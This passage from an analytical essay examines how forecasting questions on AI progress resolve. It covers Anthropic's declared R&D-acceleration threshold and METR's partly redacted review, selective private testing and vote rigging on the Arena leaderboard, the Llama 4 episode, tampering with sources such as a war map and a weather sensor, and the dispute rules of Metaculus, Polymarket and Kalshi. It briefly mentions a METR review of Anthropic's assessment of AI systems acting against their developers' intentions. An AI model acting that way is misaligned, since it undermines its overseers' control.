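The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that including more of Anthropic's recent internal models raised it from about 1.7, in the system card for a Haiku model, to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't changed, and outsiders can't run the internal models that provide the strongest evidence against this.

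Staff estimates were far higher than either figure. Employees voting by emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

A twelvefold gain for individuals could still be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the pace of improvement is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises Cotra's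 estimate to about 10.

The match with the staff polls is interesting, but it is weak support because the result depends heavily on how much labour affects the pace. If the pace grew with the cube root of labour instead, the required gain would be 8 to 27 times, even before allowing for ideas running out.

Someone without access to the company can attempt a rougher check. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. In one standard economic model, output rises by a factor of 8^s, where s is coding's share of the work, so a share of one third gives a factor of 2. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the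 factor falls to 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

### Evidence that stays inside the company

From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR neither asked for nor received access to the models. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, calling it confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence.

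The redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI, rather than other changes at the company, caused most of the speed-up. Brinsa reports that METR put AI's share of the increase at roughly 80% by October 2026, and that Anthropic's staff had no consensus. Readers therefore get the percentage without the evidence needed to challenge it. METR admitted that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

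METR has some independence. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But the companies provide the access and computing credit it uses for evaluations, and it can't do this kind of study without them.

The UK Parliament couldn't see the evidence either. On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the House of Commons business committee either the full report or the omitted information (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company keeps under review. The commercial concern is reasonable, because details of how to speed up research could help rivals do the same. That explains why the public can't see the evidence, but a committee could in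 principle read it in confidence.

Public and private versions of a report can differ in ways that matter even when neither is false. Anthropic's public August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, while a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "no".

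An outside review by METR can also involve much less access than this one did, so METR's name on a review doesn't show how much it was able to examine. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report, on AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but didn't, and it redacted nothing.

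### A threshold met on expectation

On 10 November Anthropic announced, in an amendment to the prospectus for its public share sale, that it had met the research threshold. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling.

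Zinner compares the three versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold and removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. All three versions remain public, so anyone can confirm the changes.

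A forecasting question about the threshold could easily have resolved incorrectly. If it asked whether Anthropic would declare the threshold met by the end of November, the filing makes the answer "Yes". But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest entry was the August risk report, so a resolver who checked only those pages would have answered "No". The filing wouldn't settle a question about whether any released Claude model had met the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain".

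Outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation, because Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's list of redacted material also includes forecasts for future models. Even later results may not show whether Anthropic was right, because if progress fails to double in 2027, Anthropic could have meant 2028.

| Evidence | What an outsider can check | What an outsider cannot check |
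|---|---|---|
| A retired model's old score | Saved answers, if the testers published them | How the model would do on a revised test |
| Perspective toxicity scores | The same texts, until 31 December 2026 | New texts after that date |
| Anthropic's staff surveys | The published summary | Each person's answer and how they understood the question |
| METR's estimate of a doubling | Its published ranges, and results for public models | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
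| The threshold met on expectation | The wording and date of each filing | The forecasts behind the decision |

Under the policy, the declaration means that Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally.

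### A fixed number or a judgment

The best argument for a fixed numerical threshold is that a company can't reinterpret it after seeing the result. Anyone with the policy and an honest test report can tell whether the company kept its promise. xAI's old limit of 50% on MASK had this advantage, whatever its other faults.

Defenders of judgment can reply that a number is only as good as the test behind it. Once every new model passes a capability test, a fixed limit either classes them all as dangerous or must be dropped. A number also doesn't remove the need for judgment when the measurement is uncertain. Anthropic's policy specifies a clear factor of two, but estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so someone still has to choose which analysis to believe.

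Judgment also allows a company to act sooner. Benchmark scores record the results of past research, so a rule based on them will trigger late, and Anthropic admits it has missed an acceleration before. A strict rule based on the central estimate would not have triggered at 1.97 in August or at METR's 1.9 in November, but Anthropic used its judgment and declared the threshold met.

The objection is that the same discretion lets a company delay. Anthropic's decision added to its own duties, so it doesn't look like an excuse, though a prospectus that describes rapid progress may also appeal to investors. A company that wanted to delay could have cited the same figure of 1.9, and outsiders would not have seen any internal forecasts that contradicted it. METR's review of the February report shows how hard such a decision would be to challenge. Anthropic's conclusion was right, but the published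 evidence didn't support it, and a reader with only the report could not have known whether it was right.

Discretion is therefore easier to defend when a company uses it to declare a threshold met early. If the company uses it to decide that a threshold has not been met, outsiders need to see much more of the evidence.

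## Manipulation of the source by people with a stake in it

Some people gain when a published number is wrong. An AI developer may want a higher place on a leaderboard because customers and investors follow it. Someone who has bet on the leaderboard may want a particular company to be first when the question resolves. The developer needs a score that lasts for months, and can often raise it without breaking any rule. The bettor needs the source to show a certain figure only when the platform reads it, and loses nothing if the maintainer corrects the figure an hour later.

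### When tampering pays

Tampering with a source is profitable on average if

Δp × G > C + q × F

Here Δp is how much the interference raises the chance of the resolution the person wants, G is what they gain from that resolution, C is the cost of interfering, q is the chance that someone catches them, and F is the penalty.

Suppose a bettor owns 100,000 contracts that each pay $1 if a certain model ranks first on a leaderboard, which has a 5% chance of happening. If tampering would raise the chance to 55%, the expected gain is 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000. If tampering costs $10,000 and carries a 20% chance of a $150,000 penalty, its expected cost is $40,000, so the bettor can expect to profit. Raising the chance of getting caught to 30% would increase the expected cost to $55,000 and make tampering unprofitable on average.

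The size of the market limits G, since bettors can't win more than others have staked against them. Struct's *Will Muse Spark have the best AI model on May 23 2026* shows a contract on Arena's ranking with 21 traders and $274 in total trading, which would hardly repay the effort of manipulating the ranking. Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model on October 31* reports $1.88 million in trading on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026.

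The same condition applies to developers, although their gain is harder to measure in dollars. If the leaderboard's rules allow their conduct, F is zero.

### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and then publish a score only for the model they released. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, the paper counted 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard.

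A model's measured score is its true strength plus some luck in who voted and what they asked. A developer who tests many versions and publishes the highest score is partly selecting for luck. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena, tested this by entering two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

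Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap is only statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise. If those margins are 95% intervals, each score had a standard error of about 11 points, and the initial score of the best of 27 identical copies would on average be about 22 points too high.

Arena's better argument is that the gain from luck fades as visitors keep voting after the release, because their votes pull the score back towards the model's true strength. Arena estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this shrinks to zero as more votes come in. It also criticised a simulation in the paper because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions' scores vary. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for ten versions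 in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. These can't both be right for the same amount of variation, since testing more versions can't lower the expected highest score, so neither figure is a good guide to the real gain.

Even 11 points could decide a forecasting question, because first place often depends on less and the question may close before enough new votes arrive. Some of the gain also isn't luck, since the 38-point gap between the two larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, and voters probably did prefer one of them. Arena considers helping developers find their best model a good thing, but a developer with 27 attempts is more likely than one with a single attempt to find a version that suits Arena's voters unusually well and may be no better at anything else.

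Private tests also give developers data, since they see the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 30%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test similar to Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't show how many places a model would gain on the live leaderboard.

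Some of the dispute was about definitions. Arena said open models made up 40.9% of its contests, not 8.8%. Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models separately from those that only had downloadable weights, and their two categories add up to 38.6%. The two sides also disagreed about whether the private testing was fair. Arena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, any developer could use it, and it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Singh and colleagues counted four from Cohere on the main leaderboard, all for their own experiments, and believed that only some developers knew how much private testing Arena allowed.

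Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) labels a score from private testing as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. Arena also now lists the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time and the publication of every score. Arena adopted neither in its later rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which still let developers test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. If a market's rules don't mention preliminary scores, whoever resolves the market also has to decide whether those scores count.

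A developer could also pass a safety test by reporting only its best result. Suppose it has ten versions of a model, all with a true dishonesty rate of 50%, and runs each on MASK's 1,000 public questions. The lowest of the ten results would average about 47.6%, which would pass xAI's old limit of 50%. A reader who saw only that result could not tell that there were nine others.

### The Llama 4 model that people voted for

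When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version on Arena (then called LMArena) differed from the one people could download. The Arena version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won votes. Arena added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports.

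Meta had labelled the model experimental. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could compare the answers. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

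A question about whether Llama 4 Maverick would reach Arena's top ten had different answers for the experimental and released versions. Nobody had tampered with the votes, and the ranking correctly recorded visitors' preferences. The mistake was to treat the experimental version's score as the released version's.

Arena's current rules require a developer that wants a score published before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The policy protects readers of the leaderboard but creates a new risk for forecasters, because a model that is first on Monday could be gone when a market closes on Tuesday.

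### A war map and a weather sensor

The best-documented cases involving bets come from outside AI. In November 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of the month. Polymarket settled the bet using an online map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that someone edited the map to show a Russian advance, which disappeared after the bet resolved.

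Traders had wagered $1.3 million, according to investingLive's *Event markets are begging to be gamed* (2025). Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the possible profit at up to 33,000%, so some traders could buy a $1 contract for about 0.3 cents. At that price, even a small stake would make G large.

ISW (2025) confirmed that someone made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time, and that ISW removed the edit before the next day's work began. 404 Media dates the false advance to the morning of 15 November, so the accounts differ by about a day. Responsible Statecraft reports that ISW removed the employee. ISW didn't mention betting or give a motive in its statement, so the evidence linking the edit to the bet is mainly its timing.

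Polymarket's rules for a related contract, shown in Struct's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30*, specify a second map to use if ISW's is unavailable. That rule doesn't help when ISW's map is online but wrong, as it was here. The contract also resolves "Yes" if Russia ever captures the whole town, even if Ukraine later retakes part of it. This makes sense for a question about whether a capture will happen, but it means a single false reading could settle the contract early.

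ISW now puts a note on the map while its staff are editing, and another when the day's changes are final. A contract that used only final maps would be much harder to influence with an overnight edit.

The second case involves suspected tampering with a weather instrument. On 6 and 15 April 2026, the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris rose and fell sharply in the evening, and a handful of new Polymarket accounts won large bets on the city's weather, according to DL News. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that trading on the temperature for each of those days was more than double the usual April volume. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a tampering complaint with the airport police, citing physical findings on one of its instruments as well as the data.

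One trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026). The authorities were still investigating in late April, so this is a case of suspected interference. The physical findings make the suspicion stronger than unusual bets alone would.

A day's highest temperature is easy to manipulate because a single reading can determine it. If a sensor reads 4°C too high for half an hour at the hottest time of day, the recorded maximum rises by 4°C, but the 24-hour average rises by less than 0.1°C.

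### A fake poll

In August 2026 a fake company called Median Strategies published fake polls on the Los Angeles mayoral race and on elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, shared the favourable result on social media, and several news organisations reported the figures as real. Many people assumed that someone was trying to manipulate prediction markets.

NPR found no evidence of this and reported that the stunt may not have been an attempt to rig markets (Michigan Public, *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets and the midterms*, 2026). The 21-year-old behind the stunt called it "a short-term social experiment" and denied betting on the races. He had an account on Kalshi, a US prediction market, but people with knowledge of his trades said he had not bet on the races there. A Polymarket employee said he didn't appear to have an account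 on that site, but this is weaker evidence because Polymarket's overseas site lets people trade anonymously.

On Kalshi, a contract on Bass winning rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes of the poll's release, according to PBS's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted*. On Polymarket, where a typical trade in the market that week had been under $10, about twenty accounts bought thousands of contracts in Bass's favour six minutes after the poll appeared.

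A fake poll can change what traders believe, but it doesn't change the votes that decide an election contract. Someone who bought at 63 cents and sold at 65 would have made 2 cents per contract before fees, and would have had to sell before the truth came out. Someone who could falsify the resolution source would have made 37 cents by collecting the full $1 payout. If a contract resolves on a polling average, the distinction between faking a poll and falsifying the source would disappear, because the average could include the fake poll.

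Kalshi argues that markets filter out misinformation because traders lose money if they act on it. It cites its own study of a trader who spent more than $1 million on a candidate in the Los Angeles primary and moved the odds for only nine seconds. Kalshi has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for false prices, because other traders can profit by correcting them. It doesn't work when the source itself is false, because if traders expect the platform to accept an altered map, the profitable bet is on what the map shows.

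### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

These cases are single events, and the motive is uncertain in two of them. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) looks for manipulation in thousands of similar Polymarket contracts. Each contract pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A trader who holds the contract can also trade Bitcoin, and so affect the price that decides whether it pays.

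The contract launched on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues examined 16,073 five-minute periods up to 8 April, with trades from about 243,000 accounts, and compared them with Bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each period grew by about 50% after the launch. The increase was concentrated in periods when the contract was close to even and a small push could change the result. In those periods, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news should have lasted.

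The researchers then classified as manipulated the 10% of periods with the largest final bursts relative to earlier trading in the same period. When Polymarket's prices in these periods had given one side at least a 90% chance and the burst went against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. A group of 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

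These figures probably overstate the amount of deliberate manipulation. Dai and colleagues classed an account as a manipulator if it made at least $2,000 over at least five manipulated periods, so some of these accounts may have been lucky or well informed. A large honest sale at the last moment could also make a favourite lose, so not every upset is suspicious. However, the 821 accounts roughly broke even in normal periods, which suggests that they were not just better traders.

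A change in the rules provides stronger evidence. On 7 August, a few weeks after the press reported the study's first version, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price. From 14 August, that average covered the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push moves a 60-second average by only a sixth as much as it moves the price itself. In the 79 days before the change, the final burst was about 3.3 times as large in near-even periods as in others, relative to normal trading. From mid-August to the end of October, that difference disappeared. It's hard to see why honest traders would have changed their behaviour only in near-even periods.

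Profits fell too. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts met the researchers' definition of manipulators. These accounts made $7.4 million in manipulated periods before the change and only $8,000 in such periods afterwards. I put less weight on this comparison because accounts chosen for their past success tend to do worse later anyway, and only 323 of the 921 were still trading.

Dai and colleagues also recommend a longer contract. Polymarket's 15-minute Bitcoin contract originally settled on the same kind of single price, but the imbalance in the last ten seconds rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. Over 15 minutes, Bitcoin has more time to move well away from its starting price, so a push of a given size is less likely to change the result, which lowers Δp in the condition for profitable tampering. Averaging raises C, since a trader who wants to move a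 60-second average by $10 has to push the price by $10 for the whole minute or by $60 for ten seconds.

### Would averaging protect an AI leaderboard?

No one is publicly known to have altered an AI leaderboard to win a bet. An anonymous forum post described an attack on votes, but nobody has verified the claim. The writer gwern complained that the official reply contained nothing about whether the attack had been blocked. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a successful false vote looks much like an honest one.

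*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) suggests that a few hundred false votes could improve a model's rank. This result comes from simulations on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. The researchers also tested several defences and concluded that Arena needed stronger ones. They did not try to change the live ranking, so the simulations don't show how many false votes Arena would have caught.

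Polymarket's Arena contracts usually depend on a single reading of the table at noon, US Eastern time, much as the Bitcoin contract used to depend on a single price. Averaging the score over a week would reduce the effect of a brief change, such as a false figure on the page. If a model's score were 7 points too high for one day, its seven-day average would be only 1 point too high.

Averaging would help much less against false votes. Bitcoin's price tends to fall back once a manipulator stops buying, but Arena keeps counting old votes. Someone who added false votes just before the week began could raise the average by almost the full 7 points without adding any more. Averaging would still give Arena an extra week to notice the false votes, which would raise q, the chance of getting caught, more than it would raise the cost.

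Averaging also changes what is being forecast. A model released on 29 December might be clearly the best on 31 December but have too few days on the leaderboard to win on a weekly average. Averaging doesn't stop people from betting on outcomes they control, either. NPR mentions a former congressman who bet against his own attendance at the State of the Union address. An employee who can delay a model's release by a day could similarly affect an Arena contract without manipulating the leaderboard.

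Averaging would help even less with a benchmark that has fixed answers. Kalshi has a contract on which company's model will have the highest coding score on LiveBench, a benchmark whose maintainers regularly rewrite the questions. Kalshi will read the table at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026, according to *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. In late August, Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, about two points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. If one of those scores were too high because the model had seen the answers, it would be too high by the same amount every day, and averaging would not correct it.

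Delaying the final reading would be more useful because it would give the maintainer time to investigate and correct the score. Kalshi's rules instead ignore any revision after the deadline. This stops losing bettors from pressing LiveBench to change the result afterwards, but a false score would still decide the contract even if LiveBench corrected it at 10:05.

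## What platforms do when the named source fails

Kalshi told LiveBench traders in advance that corrections after the deadline would not count. Few questions have a rule that specific, so when a source closes or changes, the platform usually applies its general rules. At Metaculus, the staff decide. Polymarket puts disputes to a vote among holders of a particular cryptocurrency, and Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, leaves most decisions to whoever wrote the question.

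### How Metaculus replaces a source

According to Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, staff assume that a question is about the "true answer", not the source itself, unless the question's author specifically stresses otherwise.

Under Metaculus policy, administrators who judge a source to be "defunct, obsolete, inadequate, or in error" should try to replace it with a functional equivalent, or they may annul the question. Because "in error" is broad, they could have ignored the false Russian advance on the ISW map, for example, even though the map was online. A question writer can override the policy by stating that the question resolves as Ambiguous if the source disappears, or that it resolves according to what the source publishes, even if that contains mistakes.

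Some authors write a separate rule for each likely problem. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize winner*, about a 2025 contest in solving abstract puzzles, specifies which leaderboard column to read. It also excludes the scores of disqualified models and moves the closing date if the organisers postpone their deadline.

Metaculus has a separate procedure for sources that change their method. If administrators consider the change minor, they use the new figures. If they consider it substantial, they generally use figures from the old method, or from another credible source with similar estimates. If they can find neither, they annul the question. Metaculus gives the example of the world's homicide rate for 2021, which was 5.8 per 100,000 people in one study and 5.0 on Our World in Data. If Our World in Data switched to the study's data, its figure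 would rise by 16% even though the number of homicides had not changed.

The answer to a forecasting question can depend on whether the administrator considers a change to the source "minor". METR's January revision moved GPT-5's time horizon from below three hours to above. If a question asked whether the horizon exceeded three hours, an administrator who thought the change minor would use the new figure and answer "Yes", while one who thought it substantial would use the old figure and answer "No". Both could defend their decision, the first because METR called the change slight and the second because it raised GPT-5's figure by 55%.

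Sometimes no equivalent source exists. One Metaculus question relied on a Microsoft report for the average cost of a ransomware kit (software for locking victims' files and demanding payment) in 2022. Microsoft published that year's report without the figure. Administrators searched for another source, found none and resolved the question as Ambiguous.

Such searches also take time that Metaculus doesn't plan for. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* set a policy of rejecting any question that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough. Reading a number off a leaderboard fits easily within that limit, but working out whether a second leaderboard uses the same tasks, settings and model versions as the one that closed could take days.

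### Ambiguous, Annulled and Resolution Councils

Until April 2023, Metaculus used "Ambiguous" for every question it could not resolve. It then added "Annulled" so that the label would show whether the facts or the question had been unclear. A question about the average price of ransomware kits in 2022 fits "Ambiguous", because there was an average price but nobody could establish it. If a maintainer openly rewrote half of a benchmark's tasks, "Annulled" would fit a question about that benchmark better, because the facts would be clear but the question had assumed a fixed test.

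Metaculus lists a missing data source among the reasons for an Ambiguous resolution, but its policy on defunct sources mentions only annulment, so the boundary between the two is not entirely sharp. The distinction matters little to forecasters, since neither label produces a score. It matters more to anyone studying why questions fail, because an "Ambiguous" resolution from before April 2023 could mean either one.

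Metaculus sometimes has to drop a question early so that forecasters still have a reason to report what they believe. It once asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. Some probably did in February, but nobody could confirm the number. If Metaculus had kept the question open in case a clearer incursion followed, it could only have resolved as "Yes" or "Ambiguous". An Ambiguous resolution doesn't lower forecasters' scores, so they would all have had a reason to forecast 100%. The same would happen if a leaderboard briefly showed a disputed score above a question's threshold and Metaculus waited for a clearer one.

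For questions that might be in the top 1% for impact, Metaculus names a Resolution Council in advance to choose the answer that best fits the question. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may pick a replacement. A council can resolve a question whose leaderboard has disappeared, even if nobody foresaw the disappearance. But forecasters have to predict the council's judgment as well as the event, and on a long-running question they may not know who will be on the council.

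### AI questions that Metaculus dropped

Some questions are scheduled to stay open longer than any council could last. Metaculus (2021) opened *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?* in April 2021, with a closing date at the end of 2299. In March 2025 it was still open, with 172 forecasters and a median answer of 2031. By the time Metaculus annulled it, 185 people had taken part and the median had moved to August 2032.

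One possible cause is that Metaculus retired the "Metaculus Prediction" in November 2024. This forecast combined users' predictions using a statistical model that weighted each user and corrected for their tendencies. If the question compared AI with that forecast, its benchmark no longer existed.

The timing fits only loosely, because the question stayed open for at least four months after the retirement. Metaculus also had a close substitute in its Community Prediction, which combines users' recent forecasts and excludes bots by default. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107 and the Community Prediction 0.108. With scores that close, the two look interchangeable, so the retirement alone would have been a weak reason to annul the question.

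The title has another weakness that would fit the label, because "better than humans" could mean better than a typical user, the best user or the crowd, and AI might pass those three in different years. Forecasters on a related Metaculus question gave a 98% chance that an AI system would beat professional forecasters in a tournament by 2030, well before the median date of the annulled question. Different people answered the two questions, but such a large gap suggests they were forecasting different achievements.

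When Metaculus (2022) asked when its own algorithm would break its record for the worst prediction, Metaculus was the source, the maintainer and the judge. Only four people made forecasts, and the question resolved as Ambiguous. If a platform stops running its own algorithm, no outside organisation can continue the series.

Metaculus annulled a far more popular question much sooner after opening it. *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) opened on 10 January 2025 and was annulled on 30 January. The question was whether people could do this through a major AI interface before 2026, and about 1,300 forecasters put the chance at 75% when it was annulled. The deadline was still eleven months away, so missing data at the deadline can't have been the cause. The fault was probably in the wording or one of its assumptions. A question like this has to specify, for example,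 whether an order counts if a chatbot places it through an ordinary delivery website.

Another annulled question depended on an official finding. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) set a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its 31 forecasters put the chance at 90%. Outside researchers estimate how much computing power developers use, but even excellent estimates could not have replaced the finding, because the question was about what the government would conclude. If the government had said nothing by the deadline, the question would ordinarily have resolved "No". The annulment therefore suggests that some other assumption failed, perhaps about how the government would reach or announce its finding.

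All four results show the label but not the reason for it. Someone who lost a well-researched forecast this way can't tell from the result whether to avoid the topic, the source or the style of wording next time. The administrator could fix that with almost no effort by adding a one-sentence reason next to each label.

### What Polymarket does if Arena goes offline

The two Polymarket contracts on Arena have different rules for a permanent closure, but under both, Polymarket waits out a temporary one. For the contract on which company has the best model at the end of 2026, Polymarket uses the first check after the leaderboard comes back. If Arena went down on 31 December and returned on 3 January, a model that joined the ranking that day could decide the outcome, even though it was not ranked at the end of 2026.

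Neither contract sets a date after which an outage counts as permanent. Polymarket resolves the Arena score contract to "No" if Arena closes permanently, so during an outage, holders of "No" would want to declare the closure permanent as soon as possible, while holders of "Yes" would want to keep waiting.

The best-model contract doesn't name a substitute source, so the choice of one could decide the result. If Arena had closed in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis and the Epoch Capabilities Index differed on whether Anthropic or OpenAI was ahead, the choice between those two indices would have determined the winner.

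### How Polymarket settles disputes

Polymarket's own staff do not normally make these choices. For most contracts, Polymarket uses UMA, a system that pays people to report outcomes and lets others challenge them:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market resolves.
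3. After a dispute, a new round begins with a new proposal.
4. If someone disputes that one too, the two sides present evidence for 24 to 48 hours, and holders of UMA's cryptocurrency token then vote for about 48 hours.

A contract that goes to a vote takes four to six days in all. If the proposer wins, Polymarket returns the proposer's bond and adds half of the disputer's.

A $750 bond does little to discourage weak challenges to large contracts. If a trader holds 100,000 "Yes" contracts and someone proposes "No", the trader could dispute both rounds and risk $1,500 in bonds. Even with a 2% chance of winning the vote, the expected gain is $2,000 and the expected loss is $1,470.

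Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?* lists the voters' four options as No, Yes, Unknown (a 50-50 split) and Too Early. An answer needs 65% of the vote, according to *All Precedents*, the guide's archive of past decisions. If no answer reaches 65%, the voters vote again. After a round with 60% for Too Early and 40% for Yes, the next round will probably move to Yes, because many voters prefer a definite answer by then. Large token holders have a lot of influence over these later rounds, and the result can change if just one of them switches sides.

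The votes have produced informal rules about sources, some of which are useful for AI contracts. Voters disregard plainly wrong data, such as a price feed that briefly shows Bitcoin at $1, and data from a source they suspect has been hacked or manipulated. Suspected manipulation would have been good grounds for rejecting the altered map of Myrnohrad. But somebody has to notice the problem and dispute the proposal within two hours, and voters may uphold a proposal that was valid when it was made even if contradictory information appears later. If a maintainer corrects a leaderboard the next morning, the correction could easily be too late.

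Some contracts give a slow source extra time, but they differ in what happens if it misses the deadline. A contract on whether a magnitude 7.0 earthquake would occur before August 2025 gave the US Geological Survey until 7 August to list a qualifying quake, after which another credible source could be used. Contracts on presidential executive orders require an order to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, by noon the following day. If it doesn't, the contract resolves to "No" even if the president signed the order on time.

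Polymarket can publish "additional context" when something unforeseen happens, but it can't use this to change a question's fundamental intent. Even clear facts don't always settle a question. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that in June 2026 traders were disputing whether an interim agreement met a contract's requirement of "permanent" peace. A better source could not have resolved the dispute, because traders disagreed about what "permanent" meant.

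### Kalshi's discretion

When its rules don't cover an ambiguity, Kalshi can decide for itself what to do. According to the law firm Steptoe, Kalshi used this power after the February 2026 Super Bowl, in a market on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the half-time show. She danced and mouthed lyrics in the background without a microphone. Polymarket, where traders had staked over $10 million on a similar contract, counted this as a performance and paid "Yes".

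Kalshi's market on the question had drawn more than $47 million in trades. Under its rules, dancing without singing or playing an instrument was not enough for a "Yes", and it was unclear whether the performer had sung. Kalshi froze trading and settled at the last traded price, paying 26 cents per "Yes" contract and 74 cents per "No" contract. One "Yes" trader complained to the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and asked for about $3,700. The regulator replied in general terms that it does not write the platforms' rulebooks.

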